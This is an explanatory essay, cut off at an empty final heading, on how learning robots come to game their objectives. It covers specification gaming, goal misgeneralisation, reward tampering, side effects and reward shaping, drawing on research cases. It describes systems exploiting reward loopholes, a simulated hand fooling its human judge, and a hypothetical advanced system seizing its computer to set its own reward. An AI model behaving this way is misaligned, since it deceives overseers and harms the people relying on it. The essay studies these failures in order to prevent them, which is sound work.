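# Why self-learning robots might act against human values: the gap between specified and intended behaviour in physical systems

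## How does a robot learn its behaviour, and where can the designers' intention get lost?

A self-learning robot gets its behaviour from training. Engineers still build the body and write much of the software, but a learning algorithm produces the rule that decides what the robot does next, using scores, recorded examples, or both. The scores and examples represent what the designers wanted, but never exactly, so the robot doesn't learn everything they intended. This gap can matter a good deal because the robot moves objects and works near people.

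*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes a household robot for tidying rooms. The designers want a clean house with everything where it belongs, but the robot's score depends on minimising visible clutter, so it may put things in the wrong cupboards and under tables. The example is hypothetical. Start-ups are only now starting to test humanoid robots for home use, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026), and experts expect wider adoption to take years.

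### Scores, demonstrations and simulators

Engineers call the learned rule a policy. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, defines it as a mapping that takes what the robot observes, its own state and sometimes a description of the task, and produces an action or a sequence of actions. For the tidying robot, the input might be a camera image with a sock in it and the output a movement of the left arm. In much current work the policy is a large neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers inside it until the outputs improve by a measure the designers choose.

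In reinforcement learning the measure is a numerical score. A reward function, which is a formula or program that the designers supply, gives the robot a number at each step. The robot tries something, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise in its standard form:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

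Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many attempts, because the robot and the room behave slightly differently each time.

Suppose the tidying robot starts with ten objects on the floor, a ceiling camera watches the room, the robot loses one point per second for every object still in view, and $\gamma$ is 1. One policy puts each object in its proper place and takes one minute per object. The first object stays in view for one minute, the second for two, and the tenth for ten, which makes 55 object-minutes and a score of −3,300. Another policy pushes each object into the nearest cupboard in twenty seconds and scores −1,100. Training favours the second policy because the reward does not depend on which cupboard the robot uses. If the camera were on the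 robot's head, the robot could score even higher by facing the wall. Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for behaviour that satisfies the specified objective without achieving the intended outcome.

Imitation learning does not need a hand-written reward function. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the algorithm trains the policy to reproduce what they did. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the data as pairs $(x_i, u_i)$ of a state and the action that the expert took in it, and calls the direct copying of actions behaviour cloning. The main alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the expert's objective from the demonstrations. Vision-language-action models, the general-purpose policies that turn images and a written instruction into movement, are also usually trained by imitation. According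 to *RL$^2$-VLA*, their training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated actions.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes learning from demonstrations as a way to circumvent the problem of specification, though one limited to what people can demonstrate. This seems to overstate the benefit, because designers who no longer write a formula still decide whom to record, in which homes, and which recordings to throw away. If the operators were in a hurry and used the nearest cupboard, the policy learns to do the same.

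Trial and error with a real robot is slow and can be dangerous. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where a virtual robot can fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. But every simulator simplifies, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), another survey, describes how the differences between simulation and reality make it harder to transfer trained systems to the real world. If simulated cups never break, training doesn't penalise a policy for throwing them into the cupboard. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the choice of training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the task specification. In this broad sense, the specified objective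 is everything the training rewards or enforces, including through the simulator's physics.

Real projects mix these methods. For *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a real home in simulation and varied it to produce 50 layouts. They recorded people steering a two-armed robot on a mobile base through household jobs in the real home, then replayed the recordings in the simulator to correct its physics. They also had a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code) generate more successful runs. This gave them 101.8 hours of training data. They then tested robots on four open-ended jobs, including "tidying the room".

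### What can go missing between the wish and the action

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification fully describes what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. Their example is a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, it finishes within a certain time and breaks nothing. The design specification might be a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, name the operations in between as working out the goal, conveying it, and translating it into actions. For a robot that learns, it helps to follow the intention through four stages: what people want, what someone writes down or measures, what the policy learns, and what happens in use.

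The designers' intention can first get lost before anyone writes code. Korinek and Balwit point out that human goals are often amorphous, meaning they are easy to grasp intuitively but hard to express. The owner of the tidying robot wants a clear floor, but she also wants to be able to find her keys tomorrow, and she wants the cleaning fluid kept away from the biscuits and the half-finished jigsaw left alone. She would not think to mention these other wishes. Homes also differ, so Mao and colleagues give the robot information about the user, such as drink preferences or the rules for sorting waste.

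Next, somebody has to turn the wish into something a computer can check. A camera can count objects on a floor but cannot tell whether they are where the family would look for them, so visible clutter becomes a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for the tidy room. Roboticists often use proxies, mostly for good reasons. When the company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, tidying a living room meant collecting scattered objects and putting them in a basket, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. This sensibly tests whether a robot can find and grasp things, though a household might consider the job half done. In one part of their benchmark, Mao and colleagues count a task as noticed if the robot touches the right object. They also cap the number of touches, since without the cap a robot that touched everything in the room would get full marks.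 Changing the proxy may only replace one loophole with another. The textbook section *Social Impact* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning messes and so might earn the most reward by creating messes to clean.

Even if the designers correctly base the reward on every object being in its proper place, the policy still learns from a limited number of rooms. If the proper place in all of them was the nearest cupboard, then "put it where it belongs" and "put it in the nearest cupboard" earn identical scores, so training cannot distinguish them. In a home with a different arrangement, the robot may skilfully go on filling the nearest cupboard. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Amodei and colleagues likewise distinguish a wrong objective from cases where the formal objective is correct but the training data is insufficient or poorly curated, or the model cannot express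 the right behaviour.

In use, the robot meets conditions that its training did not contain, a difference called distribution shift. Alper Canberk, a researcher at Sunday Robotics, explains in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* (2026) that many robots look capable in places they have seen before but struggle in a home with a new layout. He thinks the important question is whether a model has learned structure that transfers or is "simply exploiting familiarity". Mao and colleagues observed a similar problem when they started learned policies from viewpoints that were uncommon in the demonstrations. The robots often moved erratically instead of looking around. Scores on matched open-ended jobs also fell between the simulator and the real home, from 8.7 to 6.0 for a coding agent controlling the robot and from 2.4 to zero for one learned policy.

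A robot has to be fairly competent before the cupboard problem becomes visible. Robots at the level that Mao and colleagues measured fail mostly because they lack skill: they miss the sock or never find it. On tidying in simulation, the best system the researchers describe in detail, a coding agent that wrote its own control programs and refined them over ten rounds, scored 20.7 out of 100. Two learned policies working alone scored 0.7 and 1.6. Figure claims much better results for its robots. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they completed 56 per cent of trials across three chores, with only a finished job counting as a success, against 9 per cent for a comparable model that had not first trained on the company's data about human behaviour. Those are the company's own figures, which Gulf News notes have not yet been independently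 peer-reviewed, and the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### What "against human values" means

The phrase "against human values" describes the outcome of the tidying robot's behaviour and does not imply malice. The owner cannot find her keys, and she would have objected if anyone had asked her. She says the robot hid them, but it needs no notion of concealment, or of her, to do so. Amodei and colleagues call such cases accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. Krakovna and colleagues also place the fault in the specification of the task, not in the learning algorithm, which worked correctly.

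*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reserves "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and calls it a mistake if the system did not know that harm would follow. The paper is mainly about future AI systems that match highly skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that the system picked up in training. With a robot, it is hard to tell from outside whether it knew it would cause harm, because a policy that predicts the owner's annoyance and a policy with no model of her can both leave her keys in the same cupboard. Judging the robot by the outcome avoids having to settle first what it knew.

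What a robot does can differ from what its designers intended, and what they intended can differ from the interests of bystanders and everyone else the robot affects, so it matters whose values count. Korinek and Balwit draw nearly the same distinction. They use "direct alignment" for a system that pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and "social alignment" for one whose goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they admit that these can be separate parties. In a home they usually are, because a company trains the policy and a family gives the orders, and the two may want different things.

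A robot can do exactly what its makers intended and still wrong somebody else. The company 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, and owners will be able to schedule remote supervision by a human expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Market Business News advises buyers to find out when an operator connects and what the robot records. A guest has not asked these questions or signed anything, but a stranger may still be watching her through the robot's cameras while everything works as designed. Korinek and Balwit class intrusions on privacy as externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. Better reward functions and more varied training rooms can bring the robot's behaviour closer to what its designers intended, but they will not protect the guest if the designers never took her into account. Korinek and Balwit argue that such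 conflicts need norms, laws and other forms of governance.

### Four causes of the same harm

Suppose a child's medicine ends up in the wrong cupboard and nobody can find it in time. Very different histories could lie behind the same result:

- The objective was wrong, because training rewarded a clear floor and ignored where things went.
- The objective was right, but the policy learned a wrong goal from it, such as filling the nearest cupboard, because in the training rooms the two had always coincided.
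- Something malfunctioned, say a camera that blurred one cupboard door into another, although the objective and the learned policy were both sound.
- A person who meant harm told the robot to put the medicine there, and it obeyed.

Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm, through a malicious or indifferent designer or through a failure unrelated to specification. Shah and colleagues call it misuse when a user instructs a system to do harm against the developer's intent, and they warn that their categories overlap and that many concrete cases will be mixtures. The remedies still differ, because a faulty camera needs repair and a malicious order calls for limits on what the robot will do for whom. A new reward function would help with neither. An investigator could not tell from the medicine in the cupboard alone how it came to be there, and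 would need the reward function, a description of the training rooms, the hardware logs and the record of what people told the robot to do.

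## How have robots met their objective without doing the task?

Someone who finds the medicine in the wrong cupboard has to piece together the reward function, the training rooms and the logs afterwards. Researchers who train a robot in a laboratory already have these, so when the robot earns a high score without doing the job, they can usually work out which gap in the specification allowed it. Reports of this kind go back at least to 1994. Most concern simulated robots and a few concern physical ones. Two useful cases come from physical machines that are not robots.

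### The score measured the wrong quantity

In 2017 Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. As Krakovna and colleagues describe the task, the arm earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face, but only when the arm was not touching the brick, so it could not earn reward by holding the brick in the air. The arm learned to turn the red brick upside down and leave it there.

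Flipping the red brick scored almost the same as stacking it because either action leaves its bottom face at about the same height. If each brick is two centimetres high, a red brick stacked on the blue one has its bottom face two centimetres above the table. An upturned red brick lying on the table has its bottom face uppermost, which is also about two centimetres above the table. But flipping a brick takes much less skill than gripping it, lifting it and setting it down in the right place.

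Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to a reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues sketch a fuller specification, in which the red brick's top face must also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are obvious after seeing the flipped brick, but a designer who pictures the brick upright has no reason to think of them beforehand, because the height of an upright brick's bottom face is a good measure of stacking.

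Karl Sims had met a similar problem in 1994, when he used an evolutionary search to design virtual creatures that could move. The search repeatedly kept the best-scoring designs, varied them and scored the results. According to Dharna and colleagues, Sims selected for the horizontal speed of the creature's centre of mass and expected some form of walking. The search instead produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling moves the centre of mass sideways quickly. The fix was to start taller creatures farther from their target, so that they could not reach it by falling. Reinforcement learning later produced similar bodies in a two-dimensional simulation.

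### A condition was missing

Other scores measured something sensible but left out a condition that the designers took for granted. In 2004, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a robot built from Lego Mindstorms parts to follow a marked path. The robot scored for staying on the path. Its three actions were forward, left and right, so the researchers expected it to drive along the path and around the bends. But the robot could move backwards in a slow zigzag by alternating two combinations of those actions. It learned to drive along the straight first stretch, back up, and repeat.

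The researchers wanted the robot to make progress along the path, and the natural fix was to reward it for its position. Its sensors were too limited for that, so they added a reward for the action of moving forward. This is another proxy, since a robot spinning its wheels against a wall is also taking the forward action. A bicycle controller from 1998 rode in circles because of a similar omission.

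In a case from 2018, a simulated arm had to move a block on a table, and its score depended on where the block ended up. The arm could get the same result by moving the table. People who described the case called it a bug in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of simulated training environments. Anchoring the table to the simulated floor would rule out this solution. So would penalizing the arm for moving anything other than the block, though the designers would then have to decide what else in the scene mattered. In a real kitchen, an arm that drags the table to bring a cup closer might only scratch the floor, or it might pull the table away from someone leaning on it.

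### The sensors had a blind spot

According to an account that circulated on social media, the owner of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner connected it to a neural network and tried to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The score rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back. It presumably kept hitting the furniture, but the collisions no longer lowered its score. This is the only familiar example involving a household robot, and the least well documented.

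This is an informal report about a physical robot, with no paper behind it and no account of a repair, so it deserves little weight as evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The owner cared about collisions, but the score depended on bumper signals, which reliably registered collisions only when the robot drove forwards. A rear bumper would fix that mismatch. Banning long stretches in reverse would keep the robot from exploiting it, but collisions at the rear would still go undetected. People who judge a robot by eye can miss things too. One simulated hand learned to fool its human judge by hovering between the camera and the object.

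### Designers assumed something about the physical world

Robots that learn to walk have repeatedly moved in ways their designers thought impossible. Cully and colleagues (2015) used an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites to find many different gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation. In one gait, the robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without putting any feet on the ground.

Batra and colleagues (2024) found a similar gait for a simulated humanoid after deliberately removing a safeguard common in walking simulations, which ends a trial as soon as the robot's torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this cutoff saves computing time and makes learning more stable. Without it, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, fall, and spend the rest of the trial thrashing on the floor and collecting penalties for wasted energy. The algorithm estimates each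 action's value from the reward that follows it, so the thrashing would also lower its estimate of the good steps.

The cutoff also enforces upright walking, which has little to do with efficiency. Batra and colleagues removed it to see what would happen. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible and sorted them by the share of time each foot touched the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The researchers had assumed that no gait could reach 0. Without the cutoff, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, and both feet came close to 0. The researchers were looking for odd gaits, so they had nothing to fix, and restoring the cutoff would exclude this one.

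A crawling humanoid may be acceptable if someone only wants it to get from one place to another. In 2019, a simulated walker made by the hobbyist behind the YouTube channel Code Bullet hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which Krakovna and colleagues class as exploiting a simulator bug. A real robot could perhaps crawl on its hips, but it could not copy a slide that depended on faulty simulated physics.

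Bird and Layzell (2002) ran an evolutionary search directly on electronic hardware, without a simulator. The hardware was a board of programmable switches that could connect transistors in different ways, rather than a robot. The task was to produce an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a regular wave. The researchers left out capacitors, the components that normally set the rhythm, to force the search towards an unconventional design. The score rewarded any measurable output, closeness to a target frequency of 25 kilohertz, and steadiness.

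One circuit scored almost perfectly, but the researchers saw on an oscilloscope that its output frequency was jumping about. On closer inspection, they found that it was a radio receiver. The tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up signals from computers in the laboratory, which the circuit amplified. The scoring measured steadiness only over a sampling period of two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough for that. A longer sampling period might have exposed the circuit earlier. Moving the board to a room without computers would probably have exposed it too, but only someone who already suspected the surroundings would think to try that.

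Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, explained that the controller had used coils meant for another purpose and had put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists feared this strategy would eventually break something and asked the team not to use it again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and the new version kept the plasma stable without the strain. The original objective didn't include protecting the machine because human engineers had never needed to be told to do so.

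The team fixed the problem by limiting what the controller could do. They could do this because they knew which coils caused the strain and didn't need them. The Mindstorms researchers could hardly have used the same fix, because their robot needed to turn left and right to do its task.

### Interfering with the score itself

In the cases so far, the score accurately measured the wrong thing. The red brick's bottom face was high, and nothing had pressed the Roomba's bumpers. Reward tampering means raising the score by interfering with the sensors, code or people that produce it, which makes the score itself unreliable.

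Krakovna and colleagues trace the possibility to a common assumption that a system's actions cannot change the specification of its task. This holds in a closed simulator, but in the real world every specification exists in physical form, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in somebody's head, and a system acting there might alter it. In their mild example, a system that gives drivers directions earns reward for satisfying the drivers' preferences. It could do this by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. In their extreme, hypothetical example, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

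A more ordinary way for a robot to meet its objective without doing the task is through sensor errors. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) simulated this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They used the Ant, a standard four-legged simulated robot that normally earns reward for moving forward and keeping a healthy posture, and loses some for effort and hard contact. They took the idea from a fault in real legged robots. Stamping hard can overload a robot's accelerometers, which makes its measured speed too high. If the reward depends on measured speed, the robot earns more by stamping harder.

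The researchers represented the fault by a bonus in the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{normal}} + \begin{cases} 10F & \text{if } F > 400 \text{ and } v > 3.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$F$ is the total contact force and $v$ is the forward speed. A step that barely meets both conditions therefore adds more than 4,000 points, while the forward movement itself adds only a few. The normal reward still penalises hard contact, but the bonus is much larger than the penalty.

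Opryshko and colleagues then trained the Ant with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured its performance without the bonus. They trained other Ants with the same algorithm on the normal reward alone, and repeated each kind of training ten times. The robots that could earn the bonus did worse at the intended task. The researchers suspect that seeking hard impacts is a brittle strategy that never develops into a stable gait.

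Their general definition makes clear what went wrong. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the training reward, and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ for what it can expect under the reward the designers intended. A change from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ counts as reward hacking if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

The researchers can calculate the Ant's reward with and without the bonus, because they added the bonus themselves and can subtract it. On a real robot with an overloaded accelerometer, the designers would only see the total reward rise.

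Opryshko and colleagues call the Ant case a sensor malfunction and use "reward tampering" for another of their simulations, in which a robot arm has to reach a target that changes place from one trial to the next. If the end of the arm stays in a certain small region for 15 consecutive steps, the arm gets 50 extra points, as though it were holding down a hidden button. Random movement is very unlikely to trigger this bonus. TD3 consistently learned to collect it once a target fell inside the region, presumably because the arm then held still there as part of its task. In a broader sense the Ant's stamping is tampering too, since the robot's own movements corrupt the signal that sets its score. Neither robot needs any concept of a sensor or a button to behave this way.

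The experiment is good evidence that the learning algorithm will maximise a corrupted signal if it encounters one, even if its performance on the task suffers. It is weaker evidence about real legged robots, because the researchers chose the thresholds and the size of the bonus. A real accelerometer might fail less often or produce a smaller bonus when it fails, or the robot's software might discard the faulty reading.

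Opryshko and colleagues also tested a defence. Whenever the robot has an experience whose reward differs noticeably from what a learned reward model predicts, the algorithm makes two copies of the robot's current networks and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates how well each resulting policy would do, using the reward model and its existing estimates of future reward. If the estimate is lower for the policy trained with the experience, the algorithm discards the experience. The Ant's initial reward model was trained on random movement, which rarely combines high speed with hard contact, so the model had not learned to assign high reward to stamping.

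If each estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the policy's true value, the algorithm always rejects an experience that would make the policy worse by more than $2\epsilon$, and never rejects one that would improve it by more than $2\epsilon$. The factor of two arises because one estimate may be too high while the other is too low. There is no guarantee that $\epsilon$ will be small. In the simulations, protected Ants did about as well as those trained on the normal reward, but took three times as long to train (206 minutes instead of 68).

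A simpler defence worked nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training and used its predictions in place of the observed reward. This matched training on the intended reward in five of their seven tasks, including the Ant. In one of the ten Ant runs, however, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted reward rose far beyond anything the robot could achieve, while its true performance collapsed.

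Both defences depend on early data in which high scores still match the intended behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues concede that their method may accept a harmful change if the reward model already favours the wrong behaviour. The method might well not have helped with the Lego bricks, because an arm moving at random will sometimes tip a brick over, and the model would learn early on to reward this.

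### The objection from selection

A sceptic can accept that all these cases happened and still doubt that they matter much. People collect them because they are surprising, most happened in simulation, and researchers caught the problem before anyone relied on the robot.

The complaint about selection is justified. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a 2018 post by Victoria Krakovna, announced a master list that merged several existing lists, and invited readers to submit more cases. It limited the list to clear hacks and left out merely poor solutions. Krakovna and colleagues reported about 60 examples in April 2020. Lehman and colleagues (2020) gathered their collection from researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues extended the idea to the rest of machine learning with 26 accounts. Their public call asked for stories in which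 AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and not for accounts of robots that simply learned the task. They also approached some researchers directly, including people who had already told them a suitable story.

These collections can't be used to calculate a failure rate because none of them includes the total number of attempts. Sixty examples could come from a few hundred projects or from a hundred thousand. Adding the collections together would also be a mistake, because the same people and cases appear in several of them. Lehman and Krakovna both helped write the 2026 collection, which repeats the 2020 collection's stories of the upside-down six-legged robot and the falling towers.

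Only three of the 26 accounts involve a robot's body, and in all three it is simulated. Several of the others are success stories from games or science, and many of the failures concern video games or language models. Two of the three robot accounts are the humanoid on its hips and the hand that fooled its judge. In the third, one learned program set challenges for two others by changing the resistance of a robot's joints. It was meant to find useful training tasks, but it appeared to tell the two programs apart, and it made the task easier for one and much harder for the other. Two more accounts, of the radio circuit and the tokamak, involve physical equipment. The Mindstorms robot and the Roomba are not among the 26, and only the Mindstorms example is backed by research.

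Some of these experiments were also set up in ways that made surprising results more likely. Batra and colleagues switched off the safeguard that would have stopped their humanoid from crawling, Bird and Layzell withheld the component that a normal oscillator needs, and Opryshko and colleagues deliberately added the bonus. An engineer who keeps the usual safeguards should see fewer surprises.

The collections show that such behaviour occurs with quite different methods. An evolutionary search and a reinforcement learning algorithm, nine years apart, both found ways for a walking robot to move without using its feet. Dharna and colleagues take this as support for the claim that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception", which goes further than the evidence. Recurrence across methods makes it unlikely that the problem is specific to one algorithm, but it does not show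 what share of trained robots behave this way. They also report that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. This is probably a better reason to take the matter seriously, though it is testimony and not a count. In a controlled experiment, TD3 reliably learned the hidden-button trick once the arm had found it by chance. It remains unknown how often ordinary specifications contain something equivalent.

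The sceptic's objection about simulation is weaker. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is a false assumption about the world, rather than the simulator bug itself, and that designers make such assumptions outside simulators too. Often nobody states these assumptions because the detail never occurred to anyone. A designer of a real traffic system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently capable agent might find one. The radio circuit and the tokamak support this reply, since in both cases the false assumption concerned real hardware.

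Still, not every simulated exploit is relevant to a physical robot. Dharna and colleagues recount how simulated characters playing hide-and-seek learned to stand on a box and surf across the room on it, because the physics engine let them push themselves along even when they were off the ground. No real machine can do that. A robot that learned such a trick in simulation would probably just fail in the laboratory, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. Tricks that rely on a missing condition are more likely to work outside simulation, because a real table can slide too.

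Researchers caught nearly all of these behaviours early, and none of the accounts involves an injury. The tokamak controller came closest to causing real damage, since it had already strained the machine by the time the physicists objected. But the score rarely revealed the problem. Bird and Layzell needed an oscilloscope to find theirs. In one of the video-game accounts, the researchers saw rewards rising and thought their programs were learning to fight. They discovered only by watching the games that the programs were leaving the area they controlled, after which the game's own software took over and fought for them.

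Selection can also make this behaviour look rarer than it is. Of the 26 accounts, 16 were new to the public record, some of them years after the event, so researchers evidently see more of this behaviour than they publish. A list also contains only the cases that somebody noticed. The Roomba's owner might have missed the problem if he had checked only the score, which would have shown a fast robot that never touched its bumpers.

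## Why is it hard to write down what a robot should do?

The reward for the arm that flipped its brick measured the wrong point on the brick, but hand-written objectives can go wrong for several unrelated reasons. One of these, rewarding progress carelessly, has a mathematical fix. The others have no general fix, and a review of rewards for self-driving cars suggests they are common even in well-regarded research.

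### Rewards for progress

A robot that moves at random will almost never put a sock in the right drawer. If it earns reward only for a finished job, the learning algorithm gets almost no information about which movements help. Designers therefore often add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping.

The standard example of shaping gone wrong is a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the controller for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, course slides).

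Suppose each metre of approach earns one point and $\gamma$ is 1, so later rewards count in full. Riding 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points and leaves the bicycle where it was. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points for the approach, but only once. After 101 loops, the bicycle has earned 1,010 points without getting any closer to the goal, and it can keep looping to earn more.

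Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designers give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. At 500 metres from the goal, riding 10 metres closer changes the potential from −500 to −490 and earns +10 when $\gamma$ is 1. Riding back earns −10, so the loop earns 0. The shape of the loop makes no difference, because over any ride of $T$ steps the intermediate potentials cancel:

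$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every route from the start to the goal therefore collects the same extra reward, so the extra reward cannot change which route is best. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the discounted terms cancel in the same way. For $\gamma = 1$, the proof Klassen presents also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more reward is available.

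Penalising the bicycle for time does not necessarily remove the loop. In Klassen's simplified version, the bicycle loses 1 point for every step, gains 3 for a step in the right direction, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. One step forward and one step back then add up to +1, so repeating them for long enough scores more than reaching the goal. With a potential, the bicycle also loses the 3 points when it steps back, so each loop totals -2.

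Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of extra reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designers can assume more about the environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later proved that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its estimates of future reward. Safe shaping thus works like a hint about where to look first. It keeps the extra reward from making the policy worse, but it cannot fix flaws in the original reward, such as ignoring where the socks went.

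### Treating a means as an end

The bicycle's designers rewarded getting closer, which was only a means, as though it were valuable in itself. Rewarding a robot for each sensible step may not lead it to do the task roughly as a person would. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) constructs a small example in which this approach fails completely.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. When it succeeds, it enters an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step and can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on.

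Let $\epsilon$ be 1/98 and $M$ be 100. A full round then takes 100 steps on average, 98 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the designers mistakenly give 5 points per step in the intermediate state because the agent has to pass through it. A full round now earns 105 points, or 1.05 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the mistaken reward is therefore to stay there forever. Under the original reward, this policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result, even though the mistaken bonus was only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

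Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. Write $r$ for the true reward and $V_*(s)$ for the value of a state, meaning how much future reward the agent can expect from there, relative to the average, if it acts as well as possible. Their mistaken reward is a blend of the two,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

give or take a change of scale. However small a share $\beta$ the designers mix in, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

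Designers could use the same $V_*$ as a potential without harm, and Klassen notes that this would make learning easy. A potential adds reward for a change of state, so with $\gamma = 1$ an agent that stays put gets nothing extra, whereas the blended reward gives it more at every step.

A household robot picks up a sock to put it in a drawer. The robot can finish tidying only once before the family makes another mess, but it can hold a sock for as long as its battery lasts. If the designers reward every second of secure grip, it may never let go. Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of trouble when an agent cannot often return to the valuable state but can easily stay in one that only leads there. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they concede that an exact blend is probably too strict a description of real rewards. The recorded cases they cite are the bicycle, which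 they describe as circling its goal, and a boat in a racing game that kept hitting the same targets and never completed a lap.

### What the formula leaves out

Even a robot rewarded only for finishing the job can cause damage along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot loses a point per second and going around the vase takes two seconds longer, knocking the vase over scores two points higher, so training favours it. The difference would be the same if the vase were a priceless heirloom, because the reward formula has no term for vases. The broken vase is a side effect, a change in the world that the specified objective neither rewards nor penalises.

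Amodei and colleagues write that an objective which omits something "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system optimising it will often push the rest to extreme values. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passengers, which may produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently. Nobody wanted a rough ride, but driving smoothly takes longer and earns no reward.

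Adding the missing term fixes one case, but a living room contains far more things worth protecting than anyone would list. The owner of the tidying robot, for example, would not have thought to mention her half-finished jigsaw. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the robot's overall impact on its surroundings, so that designers need not list every object. Knox and colleagues warn that this penalty can share the problems of reward shaping. It also suits some jobs better than others. A robot that carries a box should leave the rest of the room alone, but a robot that tidies is supposed to change the room, so its designers would still have to specify which changes count as impact.

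### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

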